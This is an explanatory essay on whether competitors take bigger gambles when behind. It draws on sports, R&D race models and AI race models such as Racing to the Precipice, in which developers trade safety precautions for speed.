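# How being ahead or behind changes risk-taking in races, and what this implies for AI safety

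## Why a competitor who is behind may prefer a gamble

Coaches, economists and strategists often claim that competitors take long shots when they are behind and play safe when they are ahead. The claim matters in debates about artificial intelligence because companies and states are competing to build more capable AI systems, and testing a system for dangers or delaying its release slows a developer down. If being behind makes a competitor readier to gamble, a trailing AI developer might also be readier to skip precautions, though that conclusion depends on several unstated steps.

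An ice hockey team that trails near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which is called pulling the goalie. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) estimates the odds using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. In ten seconds of ordinary play, each team had about a 0.65% chance of scoring. With the goalie pulled, the trailing team's chance rose to 1.18% and its opponent's to 2.58%. On average, then, the move puts the trailing team further behind. But a team that loses in normal time gets no points in the standings, whether it loses by one goal or two. Working backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, Asness and Brown calculated that a team should pull its goalie with 5 minutes 40 seconds left if it is one goal down, and with 11 minutes 40 seconds left if it is two down. Coaches at the time usually waited until the last minute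 or so.

The leader is the competitor currently in front, and a laggard is any competitor behind the leader. The lead is the distance between the leader and the next competitor, measured in whatever unit counts in that race, such as goals, months of progress or market share. Variance is how widely a choice's possible results spread around their average. A winner-take-all prize goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first, as a patent does.

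### The arithmetic of being behind

The physicist Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, reduced the trade-off to one number. When many separate plays make up the final score, the difference between two teams follows a bell curve, and a team's chance of winning depends only on

Z = (μ − μ₀) / √(σ² + σ₀²)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the team's own score, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the opponent's. (The standard deviation measures the same spread as variance, in the units of the score itself.) The top of the fraction is the average gap between the teams and the bottom is the standard deviation of that gap. The higher the Z, the better the chance.

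Suppose a competitor expects to finish 10 points behind, and the final margin is normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 5. Its Z, the average margin divided by the standard deviation, is −2, so it wins about 2.3% of the time. If it switches to a strategy that doubles the standard deviation to 10 without changing the average, Z rises to −1 and its chance of winning rises to about 15.9%. Even if the gamble also lowers the average by 3 points, Z is −1.3 and the competitor wins about 9.7% of the time, more than four times as often as it would without the gamble. The gamble also makes a heavy defeat more likely, but the size of a defeat doesn't matter when the winner takes the whole prize.

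The same change hurts the leader. Its chance of winning falls from 97.7% to 84.1%, or to 90.3% if the laggard had to give up the 3 points. If the leader could bring the standard deviation back from 10 to 5 by giving up 3 points of its average lead, the trade would be worth making, because its chance would rise from 84.1% to about 91.9%. Skinner's example of reducing variance is deliberately fouling a basketball opponent, who then takes two free throws worth one point each instead of one shot worth two. At the same success rate, the average score is equal and the variance is half as large.

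A gamble that leaves the average score unchanged helps any laggard, but one that lowers the average helps only a laggard who is far enough behind. Doubling the standard deviation, for example, helps only if it lowers the average by fewer points than the laggard already trails by. A team that trails by 1 point and gives up 3 to make this gamble cuts its chance of winning from about 42% to 34%. In Skinner's basketball example, a team makes half its two-point shots and 30% of its three-pointers, so shooting only threes lowers its average score by 10% and raises its variance by about 90%. Against a slightly better opponent, the team should switch to threes once its deficit exceeds roughly 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

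A laggard can also widen the range of possible final gaps by taking a different research approach from the leader's. If both take the same approach, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models a laggard that takes a less promising path for this reason, so the lead tends to grow. In formal race models, as in hockey, the competitor who is behind often prefers the gamble, though only under stated conditions. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) is one example.

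### Effort, variance and safety margin

A competitor who is behind can gamble, but it can also work harder, spending more money or hours to raise its average result. It can also change its safety margin, which is the testing, delay or protection it keeps even though they reduce its speed or performance.

How much a competitor invests and how much risk it takes need not move together. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models a race between two firms in which the leader invests more, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that require the same effort on average. A study of such a race would therefore need to measure both spending and project choice to tell how boldly the follower is competing.

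Cutting safety differs from simply adding variance because it usually makes a competitor faster, which raises its average result, and adds a separate chance of disaster, which can forfeit the prize altogether. As an illustration, suppose the same laggard, 10 points behind with a standard deviation of 5, could gain 5 points by dropping its tests. If no disaster happened, its chance of winning would rise from 2.3% to 15.9%. A laggard that cared only about winning would therefore accept any probability of disaster below about 86%. The same 5-point gain would raise the leader's chance only from 97.7% to 99.9%, so the leader would refuse any probability of disaster above about 2%.

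This apparently strong reason to expect recklessness from a laggard depends heavily on the assumption that it cares about nothing except winning. If the laggard considers disaster as bad as victory is good, the highest risk of disaster it will accept falls from 86% to about 12%. If it considers disaster ten times as bad, its limit falls to 1.3%. The leader's limit is then 0.2%, so the laggard is still more willing to take risks, but both are fairly careful.

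Whether a trailing competitor gambles depends partly on who would bear the harm. A hockey team that pulls its goalie and concedes a goal hurts only itself. Disaster risk, the probability that a technology causes serious harm, often falls on people who had no part in building it. A competitor may ignore their losses, or it may be unwilling to risk other people's lives even if it would readily risk its own season. Evidence that trailing competitors choose high-variance strategies is not enough to tell which response to expect.

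### Why laggards might gamble

The structure of the prize can explain why a competitor who is behind gambles, without any appeal to psychology. When only first place wins a prize, the competitor keeps the whole benefit of a lucky result and loses almost nothing from an unlucky one. Asness and Brown compare this to holding a stock option that is about to expire worthless, whose holder wants the share price to swing even if it is more likely to swing down. By the same reasoning, a purely rational hockey team that is losing late in a game would replace its goalie with an extra attacker.

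People may also dislike a low rank in itself, regardless of the money. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk both when prizes depended on rank and when they were ranked without prizes. Students responded only to the prizes. Interim rank, a competitor's place while the contest is still running, can therefore matter to some people even when no money depends on it, though perhaps mainly in occupations that teach people to care about league tables. Some economists suspect that people especially dislike being last, and call this last-place aversion.

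The remaining explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. They asked 70 people to imagine having received 1,000 and to choose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Of these, 84% took the certain 500. They asked 68 other people to imagine having received 2,000 and to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Yet both problems offer the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The problems differ in their reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that below this point each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so someone who is already 500 down would suffer less from losing another 500 than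 they would benefit from winning 500 back.

The reference point is often what a person already has, but it can also be an expectation or an aspiration. Kahneman and Tversky mention an entrepreneur who sees a small loss as a gain because competitors are doing worse. A competitor who is behind may do the reverse, treating the leader's position as the level it should have reached and anything short of that as a loss. A large field study, *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, gives some evidence that a goal can serve as a reference point. Runners' satisfaction with their times followed the pattern of prospect theory around the goals they had set, with an additional jump at the goal itself, rather like a private winner-take-all prize.

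Loss aversion, a different part of the theory, means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates and found that losses weigh about twice as much on average. By itself, loss aversion makes people turn down even bets, so it fits a cautious leader better than a reckless laggard, although writers on this subject often use it to explain why laggards gamble. It may also be less common than textbooks suggest. In three representative surveys covering about 3,000 Americans, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found that around half would accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative average return.

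We cannot distinguish between these explanations by watching one person gamble from behind, but we could by changing the setting. If the organisers paid competitors for every point scored, competitors would no longer have the option-holder's reason to gamble, and the 3 points given up in the worked example would simply be a loss. Hiding the standings should weaken any concern with rank. Kahneman and Tversky thought that getting people to frame a decision in terms of final wealth would remove most of their appetite for risk over losses.

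### Why they might not

A competitor who is behind may also give up instead of gambling. Suppose extra effort adds one point to a competitor's average result, with a standard deviation of 5 as before. In a level race, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. For a competitor 10 points behind, the same effort raises the chance from 2.3% to 3.6%, and for one 40 points behind it makes practically no difference. If effort is expensive, the competitor who is behind may reasonably stop. In the economic model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny head start can drive rivals out, unless the firm behind has some way to leapfrog the leader. A competitor that leaves the race has no reason to cut safety for speed. One that only reduces its effort may still gamble, as the follower does in the 1987 patent model.

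Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that individuals, groups and organisations become rigid under threat. They take in less information, tighten control and fall back on what they already know how to do, which is nearly the opposite of gambling on a long shot. The theory is popular, but after reviewing four decades of work, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues concluded in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) that researchers have often strayed from its assumptions and still need to clarify which threats produce rigidity. Even where a firm does become rigid, this would preserve safety testing only if testing was already routine.

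Attention may help explain why the same person gambles on one occasion and freezes on another. *Aspirations or survival* describes four randomised studies based on the idea that people's risk-taking depends partly on which of two reference points they have in mind, the level they aspire to or the level they need to survive. In the first study, people who focused on the aspiration took the risky option more often when they were below it than when they were above it. A company that is well behind its rival but in no danger of bankruptcy may behave differently from one that is behind and nearly out of money.

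A competitor who is behind may not gamble even when gambling is the best choice. The hockey coaches had a strong incentive to win and plenty of data, yet for decades they gambled much later than was mathematically optimal. Asness and Brown suspect that coaches were protecting their reputations, since the public blames a coach more for a bold move that fails than for a quiet defeat. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports that people also avoid options that could end the contest at once, even when those options improve their overall odds.

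An AI company some months behind its rivals could hire more engineers, bet on an unusual design, shorten its safety testing, carry on as before, or drop out. A government that believes its country is behind has similar options, and can also loosen the rules for everyone in its jurisdiction. The competitor that cuts safety most may not be the one most likely to cause a disaster, because a leader with a more powerful system might do more damage with a smaller cut. Would trailing developers or states give up more of their safety margin than those in front?

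## Models of races in which competitors choose their risk

Economists have mostly studied when falling behind makes a gamble attractive, rather than whether it leads competitors to cut back on safety. In their models of research races, a competitor chooses how uncertain its progress will be. A risky project may fail and set its owner back, but it can't injure anyone, so the models leave out the risk of disaster.

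Unlike a hockey match, a research rivalry may have no end, and the firm with the better product earns more each year while the race continues. Cabral's 2003 article models an endless race in which each competitor chooses either a low-variance or a high-variance technology. It gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the low-variance technology and the laggard chooses the high-variance one. (In an equilibrium, neither competitor could do better by changing only its own strategy.) Cabral presents the result as a formal version of the saying in sport that the laggard has nothing to lose.

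In an endless race, the laggard usually has something to lose, because it could fall further behind. Whether it gambles depends on how much falling further behind would hurt compared with how much catching up would help.

### The value of a position

Suppose that two competitors are climbing a ladder, and that the lead is the number of rungs between them. The value of a position is the average payoff a competitor can expect from now on, with later payoffs counting for somewhat less. On a scale where the two competitors' values always add up to 1, the values might be:

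| Lead | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

On a graph these numbers form a stretched S, steep in the middle and flatter at both ends. If each competitor can take a fair gamble, it is equally likely to move the gap one rung in its favour or one rung against it. A laggard at −1 would end up at 0 or −2, so the gamble is worth ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.275 to it, nearly twice its present 0.15. For the leader at 1, the gamble is worth ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.725, well below its present 0.85.

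The laggard would also accept much worse odds than the leader. Gambling is better for the laggard than standing still if the chance of success is above about 22%, whereas the leader would need a chance above about 78%. Even if the leader declines to gamble, the laggard's gamble still changes the gap between them, and the leader loses the same 0.125 that the laggard gains.

A formula in Cabral's paper on increasing dominance helps to explain where the S comes from. (That paper and the 2003 article began as a single manuscript, according to Cabral's *Recent research* page.) Write v(s) for the value of a lead of s rungs and p(s) for the payoff that a competitor with this lead earns in the current period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future, and let φ be the chance that the gap grows by one rung in a period, which in this case equals the chance that it shrinks by one.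 Then

v(s) − ½[v(s−1) + v(s+1)] = ((1−δ) / 2φδ) × [p(s) − v(s)]

The left side is what a competitor would lose by exchanging its position for the fair gamble. The right side is positive when the competitor earns more today than it can expect to earn on average over the rest of the race. This is true of a leader who already earns the maximum, since its payoff can fall but can't rise. The opposite is true of a laggard who earns the minimum, so it gains from the gamble. The same algebra applies when competitors choose variance directly, because φ is half the variance of the gap's movement in one period. A leader would choose the smallest possible φ, and a laggard would choose the largest.

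Cabral assumes that the two competitors' payoffs add to a constant. The leader then dislikes variance whenever its lead is so large that another rung would earn it nothing. At smaller leads, it also dislikes variance if the competitors are patient, meaning they care about the future almost as much as the present, and the leader earns more than half of the total payoff. Such a leader is earning more than it can expect to in the long run, because over a very long race each side can expect about half. If the competitors are very impatient, the leader dislikes variance as long as each extra rung adds less to its payoff than the one before.

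With other payoffs the result can reverse. Suppose that impatient competitors earn little extra until one of them is far enough ahead to set the industry's standard, so that the five values are 0.05, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95. The fair gamble now raises the value of the leader at 1 from 0.55 to 0.725 and lowers that of the laggard at −1 from 0.45 to 0.275, so the leader wants to gamble and the laggard doesn't. Whether leaders or laggards want to gamble therefore depends on how much they would gain from a step forward compared with how much they would lose from a step back.

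### Close races

*Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models a gap that changes continuously rather than in steps. The two players' choices affect how much the gap varies but not its average change. Each player's payoff rises continuously with its lead and stays within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

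A narrow lead may not make either player cautious. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is too far ahead. In the discussion-paper version, Cabral and Anderson (2004) add that this risk-taking quickly produces a dominant player.

The S-shaped example can show one way this might happen. At a lead of 0, the fair gamble, an even chance of leading or trailing by one rung, is worth ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.50, the same as staying tied. But suppose close rivalry reduces profits, perhaps because tied firms cut their prices, so that a tie is worth only 0.40 to each competitor. Both then prefer the gamble.

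A narrow favourite may also gamble because of how risk affects effort. In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* (2025), an overconfident player chooses both its effort and its level of risk. Lower risk leaves less to luck, so effort rises. A player who believes it has a large advantage accepts the extra effort and chooses low risk, but one who believes its advantage is modest chooses high risk. The choice depends on the perceived advantage, which may differ from the real one.

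*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* supports the usual advice to maximise variability from a weak position and minimise it from a strong one, but finds that an intermediate level is sometimes best. A later section describes laboratory contests that test some of these predictions.

### Taking a different path from the leader

In Cabral's model of increasing dominance, each competitor has a fixed research budget and chooses only which of two paths to follow. The laggard gambles by choosing a different path from the leader. In his example, two laboratories must each choose a ceramic for a better superconductor. A given ceramic works for both laboratories or for neither, so the gap between them can change only if they choose different ones.

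Suppose the leader's path has a 50% chance of success in each period and the only alternative has a 40% chance. A laggard at −1 who joins the leader's path keeps its value of 0.15. If it takes the alternative, the gap shrinks with probability 0.20 (the laggard succeeds and the leader fails), widens with probability 0.30 and otherwise stays the same. With the S-shaped values above, this is worth 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.19. The laggard therefore prefers the alternative, even though it falls another 0.1 rungs behind per period on average. If the alternative had only a 20% chance of success, it would be worth 0.145, and the laggard would do better to join the leader.

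The leader, by contrast, wants to take the same path as the laggard, because its value falls from 0.85 to 0.81 if they take different paths. When both must choose at the same time, each does worse if the other can predict its choice. With two equally good paths and a sufficiently large lead, each competitor takes each path half the time. If one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half, so the lead tends to grow, a pattern called "increasing dominance". If one path is much better, both take it.

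The outcome changes if the leader can see the laggard's gamble and copy it. In the example, the leader would see the laggard commit to the 40% path and switch to it too. The gap would then stay the same, so the leader would keep its 0.85 and the laggard would gain nothing from the gamble. Both would advance more slowly than they could have on the better path, but only the gap counts in this race.

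Cabral doesn't prove this for the full race. He conjectures that a leader who sees its rival's choice first is even more likely to pull away, and that seeing the leader's choice first helps a laggard catch up. He compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat "covers" the other by matching its moves. In a race with many boats, the leader can't cover them all, and Cabral suspects that research races with more than two competitors are similarly complicated.

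Copying works because success in this model depends on the path, not on who follows it. If each laboratory's luck were independent, a leader who took the same kind of gamble would add uncertainty to the gap instead of removing it. When copying works, an observer who sees the leader and the laggard pursuing the same unpromising idea might wrongly conclude that being ahead had not made the leader cautious.

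### When a small lead ends the race

In the models so far, competitors stay in the race however far behind they fall. When staying in costs money, a laggard may prefer to leave. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole consider a patent valuable enough for one firm to pursue, but not for two to pursue to the end. Each firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, which grows only with time spent on research. A firm that starts later therefore remains less experienced as long as both continue.

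The laggard can foresee that the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against an active rival. At that point, the laggard will still expect a loss and will have to quit. The leader knows this and has no reason to leave before then, so the laggard would only be spending money on a race it will later abandon. It therefore drops out at once, however small the head start, even though discovery is partly a matter of luck and it might have made the discovery first.

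Fudenberg and his co-authors show two ways in which overtaking can keep firms competing. In the first, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one, and a laggard may get lucky and make it before the leader does. The laggard then takes the lead, perhaps by enough to make the former leader quit. Depending on the costs and probabilities, a laggard may still quit at the start. Otherwise it continues, either until a certain date or throughout the race, unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

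Overtaking is also possible when firms learn about each other's efforts only after a delay. In this version, a firm can advance by one step in a period, or by two at more than twice the cost. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. Firms that are level advance by two steps if they are near enough to the finish. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more experience wins.

A laggard who is one step behind sometimes stays in the race. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and a sprint of two steps costs 20. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader always sprinted, the laggard would quit, and the leader could then save money by slowing down. If the leader always took the single step, the laggard would sprint and force a tie, which gives each firm an even chance of the patent. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes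 the single step 40% of the time and otherwise sprints, while the laggard sprints 24% of the time and otherwise quits. The laggard's average profit is zero whether it sprints or quits. As the delay in learning about rivals shrinks, the laggard again drops out at once.

### Gambling as the alternative to leaving

A gamble can also give a laggard a chance to overtake. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors who pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race. Each chooses between a safe option, which moves it forward at a steady speed, and a risky option, which adds random movement and may be faster or slower on average. In the basic version, only the current leader can make the breakthrough that wins the whole prize.

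If both competitors play safe, the gap never closes, so a laggard who plays safe pays its running costs for nothing and should either gamble or leave. Liu finds that the laggard gambles however poor the gamble's average return is, until it is so far behind that leaving is better. It stays longer when the prize is large compared with the running cost, and leaves sooner when the gamble is worse. If the gamble had no variance, the laggard would leave even if it were only slightly behind, as in the model without overtaking.

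Whether the leader takes the risky option depends on how much faster it is, on average, than the safe one. If it is no faster, the leader never takes it. If it is much faster, both competitors take it whatever the size of the lead. If it is moderately faster, the leader takes the risk only when it is well ahead and the laggard is close to quitting. At that point a lucky result makes the laggard quit for good, and an unlucky one probably still leaves the leader comfortably ahead.

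The boundary between "somewhat faster" and "much faster" is

π / σ = ½ √(r + λ) × f(λP / c)

where π is the extra average speed of the risky option and σ is the standard deviation it adds over one unit of time. P is the prize, c the running cost, r the discount rate and λ the rate at which the leader achieves the breakthrough. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as the race becomes more profitable. Suppose that λ is 0.2 a year, which gives the leader an 18% chance of finishing within a year, that r is 5% a year, and that λP is four times c. The boundary is then about 0.22. If the risky option spreads a year's progress by a standard deviation of one year, the leader takes it at every lead only if it also adds at least 0.22 years of progress a year on average.

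Skipping tests usually speeds a developer up, so it is more like Liu's faster gambles, which leaders sometimes take too, than like a desperate gamble. In a model without disasters, the leader has little reason to refuse these faster gambles. If leaders in real races keep larger safety margins, they must do so mainly because of what they would lose in a disaster, not because leaders avoid risk as a general rule.

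### Working harder from behind

In Liu's model, the laggard can't catch up by working harder because effort is all or nothing. Where effort can vary, models differ on whether the leader or the laggard works harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more, the laggard favours the riskier path, and firms compete more vigorously in the second of two stages. This fits a general feature of races with stages, which is that the reward for the next success grows as a firm approaches the finish, so the leader has more reason to spend.

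Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, treats progress as a stock of knowledge instead of a series of stages. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its current research and the knowledge it has already built up. The more a firm knows, the more it can cut its spending and still have a good chance, so the leader can cut more than the laggard. The laggard then outspends the leader, and the gap narrows.

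Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, excluding a few percent because of numerical problems. In half of them, each additional unit of knowledge raised the chance of discovery by the same amount, and the laggard always spent more than the leader. In the other half, each additional unit raised the chance by more than the one before, and the laggard outspent the leader whatever the size of the gap in only 13% of cases. More often, the laggard held back its spending until it had enough knowledge of its own to make spending more worthwhile.

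A laggard can outspend the leader and still be less likely to win. In one of the simulations with constant returns, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard spends more throughout, but its share of the wins is only about 14% if the race ends almost immediately and rises to 28% over the longer run. The leader's advantage also explains why it can ease off.

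These results depend on the assumption that a firm's knowledge can still lead to a discovery after the firm stops working. Doraszelski expects that if knowledge were useful only in combination with current research, the leader would have more reason to spend and the pattern would shift back towards increasing dominance. The laggard in the model also has no risky project to choose, so the model can't be used to predict whether a laggard that works harder would gamble as well. Data on real research races, discussed later, give some evidence about effort.

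### When the claim holds

The table applies the claim that leaders play safe and laggards gamble to each of these settings.

| Condition | Leader | Laggard | Does the claim hold? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient players, limited payoffs, a wide gap, and choices that change only variance | Plays safe | Gambles | Holds | Anderson and Cabral |
| Neither player far ahead, under a further condition on the race | Gambles | Gambles | Fails for the leader | Anderson and Cabral |
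| A player believes that it has only a modest advantage | Chooses high risk | Not the focus | Fails for the favourite | *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments* |
| Impatient players, and a payoff that rises steeply only at a large lead | Gambles | Plays safe | Reverses | Altered S-shaped example |
| Two paths of nearly equal promise, a large lead, choices made at the same time | Favours the better path | Favours the worse path | Holds, and the lead tends to grow | Cabral |
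| One path much better than the other | Takes the better path | Takes the better path | Fails | Cabral |
| Leader sees the laggard's path and shares its luck by copying | Copies | Gains nothing from being different | Fails, because both take the same path | Worked example; Cabral conjectures that the leader benefits |
| Staying in is costly, and the gamble is no faster than the safe option | Plays safe | Gambles, then leaves if too far behind | Holds until the laggard leaves | Liu |
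| The gamble is somewhat faster on average | Gambles only when the laggard is close to leaving | Gambles, then leaves if too far behind | Holds except at large leads | Liu |
| The gamble is much faster on average | Gambles | Gambles, then leaves if too far behind | Fails for the leader | Liu |
| The race can support only one firm, and overtaking is impossible | Continues alone | Leaves at once | Fails, because the laggard gives up | *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* |
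| Accumulated knowledge has constant returns, and firms choose only effort | Eases off | Works harder | Not tested, because neither firm chooses variance | Doraszelski |

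## AI race models in which each developer decides once how much safety to keep

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Unlike in the races described so far, the winner's carelessness can be a disaster for every competitor. Each team has a capability c and chooses, once, a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%.

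Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

A team can gain ground only by giving up safety. Its capability is fixed, so working harder doesn't help, and its score follows exactly from its capability and safety, so it can't bet on an uncertain method. The teams also have no special dislike of being behind, so if laggards cut more safety than leaders in this model, they do so because of the prize and the danger.

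### When everyone knows who is ahead

The first case is public information, in which every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is the most capable team, and D is the gap in capability between it and the second most capable team.

If the leader keeps a safety level s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − D. If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its AI is safe with a probability just under s − D, and that is also its payoff, because its own safe AI is worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It therefore declines to overtake if

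s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ D / e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing first place, so it sets its safety at D/e, capped at 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.4, and the disaster risk is 60%. If the leader kept 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, and staying behind would be worth 0.3, so it would overtake. When the leader keeps 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are each worth 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can keep full safety, and the disaster risk is zero.

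In the 60% example, the second team never builds the AI, yet it keeps a safety level of 0.2, half the leader's. If it kept more, the leader could be more careful and still win.

### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A team can win by taking risks when µ is small, but cutting safety gains little when µ is large because capability mostly decides the race.

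If there are two teams and each team's safety is proportional to its capability (s = kx), a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. These cases have probability x/µ, so the added risk lowers the team's expected payoff by εx/µ.

In return, the team overtakes a rival who is slightly more capable. Stronger teams also keep more safety, which means that scores lie closer together than capabilities: one more unit of capability adds only 1 − k to the score. A cut of ε therefore overtakes any rival who is stronger by up to ε/(1 − k), and the chance of facing such a rival is ε/((1 − k)µ). Winning instead of losing to that rival is worth e × s, or ekx. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

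ekx / (1 − k) = x, which gives k = 1 / (1 + e).

With n teams and an enmity of e, the same reasoning implies that a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore keep less safety. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team keeps x/2.

### Cutting most and causing the disaster

If capabilities in that last case range from 0 to 2, a team's safety level equals its chance of winning, because both are x/2.

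| Capability | Safety level | Chance of winning | Disaster risk if it wins | Chance that it causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The weakest team in the table would be by far the most dangerous winner, but it seldom wins, so it is no more likely to cause a disaster than the strongest team, which takes nearly every precaution. The middle team is the most likely to cause one, because it wins half the time and takes fewer precautions than the strongest team.

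Being weak is also different from being behind. In this model, the more capable of two teams wins under both public and private information, so the team that is behind never causes the disaster. A team with a capability of 0.2 wins only if its rival is even weaker, which means it is ahead, though under private information it doesn't know this.

If enmity is still 1 and the two teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the stronger team keeps a safety level of 0.95 under private information, and the disaster risk is 5%. Under public information it sees that its lead is only 0.1 and keeps a safety level of 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. If the rival's capability is 0.2 instead, the risk is still 5% under private information but zero under public information. Risk is therefore high under private information when the winner expected to be behind, and under public information when the leader has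 a close rival.

The laggard still adds to the risk. A leader with no rival would keep full safety, and under public information it gives up safety only because a developer behind it is ready to give up more. A regulator would therefore have reason to watch both the likely winner and the developer with the fewest precautions, because the second, though about to lose, may help explain why the first has cut its testing.

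### Whether it helps to know

In a further version of the model, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each of n teams then has the same chance of winning, 1/n, and each keeps a safety level of µ/(en), up to 1. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

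| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.05, µ = 1 | 0% | 37% | 5% |

The best-known conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice* is that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Only the top row fully fits this conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

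The result for large µ follows from how many conditions must hold at once for the winner to take risks. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the winner takes risks if one particular rival is close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

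The 37% in the bottom row looks odd, because teams that hardly mind losing have little reason to skimp on safety. The figure depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. At an enmity of 0.05, capabilities between 0 and 1 turn into scores between 0 and about 0.05. A team in the middle that raised its safety by 0.03 would fall behind the weakest possible rival, which takes almost no precautions, so being even slightly more careful risks letting a less careful team win. I would be wary of any policy for keeping capabilities secret, or for publishing them, that relied on such small differences in score.

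### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. With a publicly known lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5, and zero at 0.2 or below. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Enmity is how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster, so the realistic level depends on what the disaster would be. If it would kill everyone, a team with an enmity of 0.5 regards a rival's safe AI as half as bad as everyone dying. That seems extreme for two companies with similar aims, but it may be less extreme for a government that expects an enemy to use AI to dominate it.

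Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under private information from 56% to 72%. But at µ = 5 the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, even though a team with capability below 3 keeps less safety against four rivals than it would against one. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With public information, the risk at µ = 5 rises from about 10% to 22%, because a leader with four rivals is more likely to have one close behind.

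In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Beyond a critical number of firms in the model, they race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off. Dividing the same total resources among more firms also increases spending on speed and raises the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

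### When the better score doesn't always win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the two-team model but let luck play a part. If the teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

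exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain, and the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

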